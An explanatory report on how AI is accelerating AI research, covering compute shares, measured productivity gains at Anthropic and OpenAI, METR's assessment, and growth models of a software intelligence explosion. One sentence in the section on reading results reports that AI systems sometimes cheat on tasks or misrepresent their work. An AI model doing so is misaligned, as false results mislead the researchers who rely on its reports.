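Together the five had about 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the total. If chips take two quarters to install, the share rises to about half, because fewer of the world's chips would have been running. The other chips served smaller developers, openly available models, and uses such as choosing advertisements, which a better way of training language models may not help.

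A software improvement can reach chips already installed, but if one company keeps it secret, it could add less to world capacity within a year than an equally large improvement in chip design. If OpenAI alone doubled the efficiency of its software, world capacity would rise by about 11 per cent. If all five developers did so, it would rise by 38 per cent. Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of AI compute and sells to almost everyone. If it introduced a chip twice as good and kept a 60 per cent share of deliveries, world capacity after one year of 2.6-fold growth would be 37 per cent higher than without the new chip.

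A company that discovers how to double its software's efficiency doubles its own capacity, whatever its share of the world's chips. However, leading developers add chips faster than the world as a whole, so they benefit from new designs sooner. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, after a year of deliveries, a chip twice as good would give it 2 − 1/4 = 1.75 times the capacity it would otherwise have had. The software improvement would still give OpenAI more capacity than the new chip, both in the months before the first delivery and throughout the following year.

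A developer can also get more chips by renting them. A developer whose software gets twice as much work from a chip as anyone else's can outbid the chip's current user and still make a profit. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But price and existing contracts limit how much a developer can rent. The hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much.

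These companies' share of the world's compute is likely to grow. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's has been tripling each year. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. A software discovery by either company would then reach far more chips than it would today.

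Discoveries also spread to chips that the discoverer does not control. Other companies may find the same method independently, hire people who know it, or read about it. Wissner-Gross cites an estimate that openly available models are three to six months behind the best closed ones. This gap roughly measures how long the rest of the world takes to catch up by all these routes, and it is similar to the delay before a new chip design yields its first chips.

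## What AI labour does in software research

Once found, a software improvement can reach installed chips within days. Finding one takes several kinds of work, and AI is much better at some than at others. Ordinary job statistics are too coarse to show the difference. As Epoch AI points out, the first task listed for computer scientists in O*NET, an American catalogue of occupations, is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI therefore made a finer list for AI research, with six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and data, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them.

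OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies this list to the text that the company's AI agents produce for its researchers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were producing more of everything, especially technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. One likely reason is that a decision about what to study takes far fewer words than the program that carries it out.

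### From choosing a question to the next step

People still choose the research questions. At OpenAI, they set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. According to Chan and colleagues, Google reports that its staff use AI to some degree in almost all research ideation and technical design. They also note that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work. Ranking existing ideas is a narrower skill than seeing which problem deserves attention.

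AI can design experiments once people have fixed the question and the measure of success. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic says the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells. The agents also had about ten times as many working hours as two people have in a normal week, so the comparison shows the benefit of plentiful labour more than the skill of each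 agent.

AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other stage of software research. As of May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. People set the goal and review the result, with help from another copy of Claude that reads each proposed change first. Anthropic ran this reviewer on its past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. If people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, their review will limit the speed of the whole process.

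Agents also run experiments and repair them when they fail. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines with little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took two hours instead of the usual two or three days. At OpenAI, attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Longer tasks still need supervision. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

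AI does best when it can run a program, measure the result and try again. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. However, people still choose the goal and the tests in advance, so the exercise doesn't measure how well AI would make those choices.

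The last stage is to read the results and decide what to do next. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended research problems. At each moment, the researcher had chosen a direction that led the session astray for a while. Anthropic showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, made the better choice 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64 per cent of the time.

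Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researcher had chosen badly, so the 51 per cent does not mean that Opus 4.5 had a researcher's judgement. The rise to 64 per cent is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments. The rise is about twice the sampling error for two tests of that size, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. People also have to decide which results to trust. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and a false result can send later experiments in the wrong direction.

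### How much of the research AI does

The measurements Anthropic proposed in September include an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated each kind from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

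By this measure Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. The rise may look steeper than the underlying change, because gradual improvement on a task counts only when the task reaches the next level. Claude also graded its own contribution. But the estimate could be too low, because Anthropic weighted each category by the staff time spent on it (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*), which gives little weight to tasks that AI has made quick.

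The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much AI speeds up research. The largest figure for the speedup is based on lines of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

People ask for more code when it takes less work to produce. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because much of the extra code would have little value. Some of the extra code is useful but would never have been worth a person's time. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic is unlikely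 to have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

Research also needs work other than coding. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code, and every finding takes code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as many findings, using twice as much code. If they had eight times as much code, most of it would go unused. This argument appears in a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, who was giving his own opinion. In practice the proportions are not fixed, because a researcher can write ten versions of a program instead of working out which one is best. But replacing thought with code has diminishing returns.

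Anthropic's staff estimated a gain about half as large as the figure for code. In March 2026 the company asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. In August 2025, 132 of its engineers and researchers had reported a gain of about 50 per cent (Anthropic, 2025).

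People find it hard to estimate how much they would have done without a tool they use all day. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for this difficulty, its small sample and its framing, and the same doubts apply to the March poll. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a way to check the poll's result. Redwood guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, while METR has guessed that 3.5 times as fast would be enough. If the poll was right, Anthropic's research should have been moving at roughly double its former pace.

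METR later tried to measure that pace directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If that share is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its former level.

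The estimate depends heavily on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different treatments of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

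Even so, the estimate casts doubt on the company's August report, which put AI's effect below a doubling. In a separate review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in mid-July. Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as evidence that the company already has.

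OpenAI's figures measure the amount of AI labour more than its effect. In mid-August 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a human researcher worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. Running time can include failed attempts, so an hour of it is not equivalent to an hour of skilled work. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, but by August the company had many more chips, which would have raised the number without help from AI.

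### Why AI companies automate their own research early

AI research is as digital as other office work, and Chan and colleagues point out that it has many clear measures of success, such as the speed of a program or a model's score on a test. An agent can change a training method, run a small experiment and see within hours whether the change helped, while a chemist or a car designer usually has to wait for something physical to happen. Developers can also use this quick feedback to train AI to do the research, by letting a model attempt many research tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed.

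AI companies also have data on their own work that no one else has, including their code, failed experiments, and the discussions in which researchers decided what to try. An AI company can use this data and change how its research is done without another firm's permission. To automate insurance claims, it would need an insurer's records and permission to change how the insurer works. The people who built the model are also there to correct its mistakes, and the company has a strong incentive to automate its research because faster research gives it an advantage over competitors.

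Quick feedback makes some parts of research much easier to automate than others, so Patel could still be right that a few people's ideas set the pace. Anthropic responds to such doubts by arguing that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude does this kind of work well. Even if AI never learns to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work. How much this helps depends on how many good research directions people can supply, which the counts of code and running time do not measure.

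In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent can do more good work for users who understand the subject better. AI companies employ many of the leading experts on AI, so they can expect more from the same agents in AI research than in fields where they have no specialists.

### Chips for thinking and chips for experiments

A company has to divide its research chips between running its AI researchers and running the experiments they design. The researchers are models that read, reason and write code, and their experiments mostly involve training and testing other models.

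Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for research. Each AI researcher needs 2 chips to think and designs experiments that use another 8. The company can then support 10,000 AI researchers, and experiments use 80 per cent of the chips. If better software lets each AI researcher think with 1 chip instead of 2, the number of researchers rises only to about 11,100, because each one still needs 8 chips for experiments. If the improvement also halves the chips needed for experiments, the number doubles from 10,000 to 20,000.

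The company could instead have its AI researchers think longer before each experiment. They could check the code for mistakes, predict the outcome and drop experiments that would teach them little. The best split between thinking and experiments therefore depends on how well one can replace the other. The evidence on whether a shortage of experiments would cap progress is mixed.

Spending on inference for research is already substantial. By mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Anthropic's project on weak supervisors cost about $22.50 for each hour an agent ran.

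Companies can move chips between research uses within days. In August 2026, OpenAI placed security restrictions on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent. An increase in chips assigned to other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so the total hardly changed. The total covers only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Still, the episode suggests that a company can quickly correct a poor division of research chips.

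### Efficiency and capability

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, models how AI and human researchers would share the work. The model counts only the chips that AI researchers use to think. It holds the number of these chips and the number of human researchers fixed. AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, which is how much work each chip does on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, Tadepalli counts this as efficiency, because he assumes that doing a task better is equivalent to doing it with fewer chips.

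Let *L* be the number of human researchers, *X* the AI labour measured in equivalent researchers, and *α* the share of tasks that AI can do. As in Jones's model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *σ*, is below 1, so neglected tasks hold back the rest. A company that wants the most research from its people and chips should then follow one of two rules:

- If *α* is below *X* / (*L* + *X*), people should do only the tasks that AI cannot do, and AI should do all the others.
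- If *α* is above that level, AI labour is spread so thinly that people should help with its tasks too, until every task gets the same amount of labour. Research output is then *L* + *X*.

Under the first rule, research output is:

*R* = [*α*<sup>1/*σ*</sup> *X*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *α*)<sup>1/*σ*</sup> *L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

With an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to *R* = 1 / (*α*²/*X* + (1 − *α*)²/*L*). The table applies it to an invented laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, who would produce 1,000 units of research without AI.

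| AI labour, in equivalent researchers | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 75% | AI can do 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 3,600 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 18,000 | 3,789 | 10,667 | 18,182 |
| Unlimited | 4,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 |

Greater efficiency gives the laboratory more AI labour, which moves it down the table. The share of tasks that only people can do stays the same, so those tasks limit research more tightly. When AI can do half the tasks, doubling AI labour from 9,000 to 18,000 raises research by only 5 per cent. Greater capability moves the laboratory to the right. People can then concentrate on fewer tasks, but the same amount of AI labour is spread over more work. With 9,000 AI researchers, output stops rising once AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks. The bottom row matches the fourfold and hundredfold limits in Jones's model, where AI labour was free and unlimited. With a limited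 supply, automating 90 per cent of the tasks speeds up this laboratory only tenfold.

A lasting acceleration therefore needs progress in both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli calculates a separate return to research for each, and both returns must exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion with fixed chips and staff. The return for efficiency is *r* measured in doublings of AI labour, and the return for capability is *r* measured in doublings of the limit in the bottom row.

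The central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency has grown only slightly faster than research staff.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person takes. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people. If people had to do half of all the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20 per cent and the next to 8 per cent. Only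 about 46 per cent of the growth in the time horizon comes from software. After allowing for that, the return for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. The return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent, so efficiency is more likely to be the constraint in the long run. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are weak and come from different periods. Estimates of efficiency progress alone differ tenfold.

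In the near term, capability probably matters more. A leading AI company already has chips for far more AI labour than it has human researchers, which places it towards the lower left of the table. If Claude could do only the 26 per cent of tasks that it led in August, unlimited AI labour would multiply Anthropic's research output by at most 1 / 0.74² = 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5. Staff reported a larger increase, possibly because Claude also speeds up tasks that people lead. The model leaves out this partial help because it treats each task as one that AI either can or cannot do.

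The estimate for capability also assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. The work that people still do at Anthropic and OpenAI does not fit this assumption well. Agents can write code for hours, but people still choose between experiments, which may take a researcher only a few minutes. If short decisions like these are the last to be automated, the share of work left to people will shrink more slowly than we would expect from the time horizon.

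## When software research stops being the best use

Each doubling of software efficiency takes more work than the one before, but if AI does the research, each doubling also doubles the workforce. The returns to research, *r*, measure which effect is stronger.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with hardware that at first runs a single AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress then slows even though the workforce doubles each time. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds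 up.

Each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the last. The workforce is also twice as large, so the doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>/2 times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes 30 days and the number of chips is fixed.

| *r* | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Time to a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
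| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | 121 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 days |

Shulman assumes 25 to 35 per cent more effort for each doubling, which corresponds to an *r* between 2.3 and 3.1, close to the bottom row.

Progress can be fast for a while even when *r* is below 1. When *r* is 0.7, software improves 32-fold in less than a year. A fall in *r* below 1 doesn't by itself make another use better, because an owner compares software research with the alternatives rather than with a fixed threshold. Owners would therefore move AI workers out of software research gradually as its returns fell.

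### Estimates of *r* for software

Researchers usually estimate *r* by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort grew. Across many kinds of algorithm, for example, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28 per cent a year. American employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which implies an *r* of about 4. Forethought advises being particularly cautious about that figure, since few programmers work on improving algorithms.

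Epoch AI made more careful estimates for five fields. It found an *r* of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan within a set of limits), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. The figure for image recognition is the most relevant to modern AI. It is based on the computing needed to train a system to a given accuracy and the number of researchers in the field. Its 90 per cent interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

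The five estimates come from fields other than language models and leave out new capabilities, so Forethought adjusts them. Counting new capabilities might double *r*, and counting gains that multiply with better training, such as faster ways of running a model, might add up to as much again, giving a range of about 1 to 4. But past researchers had more computing power every year, and allowing for a fixed stock of chips lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) reports a related estimate by Davidson and Houlden of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought concludes that software progress alone has about an even chance of accelerating.

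The adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move the estimate across 1. Tadepalli's central figure of 1.07 for efficiency, which comes from different data, is also too close to 1 to establish whether the true value is above or below it. The adjustment for a fixed stock of chips matters most for the order in which AI labour goes to different uses, because it determines how soon extra AI researchers stop being worth the chips they run on.

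### Compute for experiments

AI companies spend most of their research computing on work other than training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and the final training runs of its released models took 9.6 per cent of that. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never released.

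The figures measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments' share of actual computation is somewhat smaller than their share of spending. How much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study this with a formula for the speed at which software improves:

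d*A*/d*t* = *θA*<sup>*φ*</sup> *F*(*K*, *L*)<sup>*λ*</sup>

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, *K* is the computing power for research and *L* is research labour. The exponent *φ* describes how the difficulty of finding improvements changes as software gets better, *λ* allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and *θ* is a constant. The production function *F* combines the two inputs:

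*F* = [*γK*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

The weight *γ* is the importance of compute, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Once AI can do the research, better software increases *L* but leaves *K* unchanged. Whether progress then accelerates without limit depends on *σ*:

- If *σ* is above 1, labour can stand in for compute. Progress accelerates if *λ*/(1 − *φ*) is above 1, and this ratio is *r*.
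- If *σ* is exactly 1, the requirement rises to an *r* above 1/(1 − *γ*). If compute has a weight of two-thirds, *r* has to exceed 3.
- If *σ* is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps the research effort. Progress accelerates only if *φ* is above 1, which would mean that improvements get easier to find fast enough for a constant human staff to cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

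Data from AI companies suggest a weight of about two-thirds, according to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. With *σ* at 1, a weight of two-thirds cuts the effective returns to AI labour by two-thirds, to below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how companies responded to prices. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per employee by *σ* times 10 per cent. They collected 27 observations of wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated *σ* at 2.58, which implies that labour would replace compute easily.

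They then re-estimated *σ*, replacing research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, because larger models may need larger experiments. The new estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

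The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of one experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Companies bought so much more compute as it became cheaper that labour's share of their costs fell, as happens when buyers can easily swap one input for another. Measured in experiments, however, companies spent a growing share of their money on the input that was becoming more expensive, as happens when buyers can't manage without something.

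Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that everything other than the final training runs cost three to nine times as much as those runs, though the categories differ somewhat. An error that stayed the same over time would not affect the estimates of *σ*, but a change in the ratio as companies grew would, and no one outside the companies knows how it changed.

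### How fast research could go with fixed compute

If *σ* is below 1, adding AI researchers can speed up progress only to a certain limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this limit with equal weights on compute and labour. The middle column below applies the same formula to a thousandfold increase in research labour.

| Elasticity between compute and labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum speed |
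|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1.00 | 32 times | no maximum |

A well-known estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same figure held for AI research, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress about sixfold, and the rising difficulty of finding improvements would then slow it down again. Epoch AI has used this comparison to argue that software progress on its own would soon fizzle out.

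Forethought thinks an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 is more likely. One of its arguments is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the leading models matter, and these grow along with the models. Forethought replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer experiments of this kind were possible, yet software progress did not slow down.

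Researchers can also learn much from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A large staff of AI researchers could stop each experiment as soon as the answer was clear and compare the result with every earlier one. They could concentrate on work that needs little computing, such as fine-tuning and better tools for existing models. They could also become more skilled as they became more numerous, which the estimates from manufacturing do not capture. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers in which the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

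The success with GPT-4 is good evidence that researchers can predict how a known method behaves at a larger scale, but weaker evidence that they can find new methods by experimenting on small models, since some ideas work only in large ones. Forethought itself suggests that past researchers may have kept finding easy improvements because each new generation of chips let them work at a scale nobody had tried. If so, easy improvements would run out with a fixed stock of chips.

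Forethought also judges that a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible, and infers that the elasticity must be high. It acknowledges that someone who expects a low maximum could use the same argument to infer a low elasticity. Its overall estimate is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year despite the bottleneck, which is much more cautious than its reading of *r* alone would suggest.

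For an owner deciding where to put AI labour, the return to the next worker matters more than the maximum. If the elasticity is 0.71 and a company already has a thousand times today's research labour, doubling its AI researchers would speed up progress by 4 per cent, while doubling its compute would speed it up by 91 per cent. The company would do better to move AI researchers to work that gets it more computing power long before software progress stopped.

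### Limits on parallel work

Even with plentiful compute, there would still be limits on how many AI researchers a company could use. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one. Extra researchers help only if the company can divide the work among them and combine the results.

Standard growth models allow for some duplication of effort, through exponents like *λ*, but they still assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this cannot hold for very large numbers of researchers. No number of engineers will double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements,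 usually over several rounds.

Trammell, who heads Epoch AI's economics work, describes two limits of this kind in AI research. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one much shorter. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, share what they learn and spread out over the promising directions. This may be harder for copies of one model, which tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr together.

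He treats the tools and methods that let researchers work in parallel as a separate technology, which he calls parallelisation technology. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is an example. At any time, the useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb. If the technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than AI itself, an intelligence explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the rate of progress only once.

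A new copy of an AI researcher starts with everything the other copies know, and copies can exchange code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, followed by a slower rise. No one has measured the limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time.

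This limit could move labour out of software research even while software was improving very fast. If a company with a million AI researchers could coordinate only 100,000 of them on software, the other 900,000 would add almost nothing there, whatever the value of *r*. They could design chips or do paid work without slowing software progress.

### Weak links in research

The limits described so far apply even if AI can do every research task. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies what happens when it can't. He points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls the slow tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

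Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this idea into a model of the American economy in which automation speeds up the production of goods and the discovery of new ideas. New ideas make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. They fit the model to decades of data and run it forward in two versions. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060. In both versions growth accelerates for decades, and it explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

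These dates are a poor guide to AI research. The model covers the whole economy, where many tasks are physical, and its data on which tasks companies automated each year come from asking ChatGPT. Its mechanism still applies to AI research, and the evidence for weak links in research is fairly broad. Benjamin Jones, whose model of a laboratory the earlier sections used, cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. In nearly all of them, the elasticity between team members' contributions was below 1, with a median of about 0.5.

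He also explains why software research might be less affected. A very capable AI could speed up progress enormously in fields where almost every task is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. It would help far less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. By this reasoning, AI labour should achieve more in software than in most other research. However, AI research is only partly like software design, because finding a better training method takes experiments on thousands of chips. Writing faster code for an existing model fits his description much better, so it may keep attracting AI labour after a shortage of compute limits the search for new training methods.

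### Room left before physical limits

Even without these bottlenecks, software can't improve for ever on the same chips. At the physical limit *r* is zero, because further research wouldn't help. Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) through software, 6 through chip technology and 5 through chip production on Earth before reaching the limits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains the calculations, with a slightly higher figure of 13 for software.

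The estimate for software starts from the human brain, which does roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the course of a person's learning. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train, so software could improve by five orders of magnitude before AI learned as efficiently as people do. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their time on focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible way to learn. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

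Both parts of this sum are weak. The figure of 10<sup>29</sup> assumes that training compute grows again by the same factor as it did between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. If developers reach expert level with only 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is reportedly more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, the gap to human learning shrinks from five orders of magnitude to two. The additional 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are a guess about algorithms that nobody has invented, and that range spans a factor of 100 million.

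The estimate for chip technology has a firmer basis, because physics sets a minimum to the energy that ordinary computing uses. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information takes at least a small, known amount of energy. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erasures for each 8-bit operation, which allows 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Present chips manage about 10<sup>13</sup>, which leaves room for an improvement of about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The current kind of chip could achieve only about two of these. That figure is based on *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, which finds room for a further 50- to 1,000-fold gain. The rest would need a kind of computer that does not yet exist.

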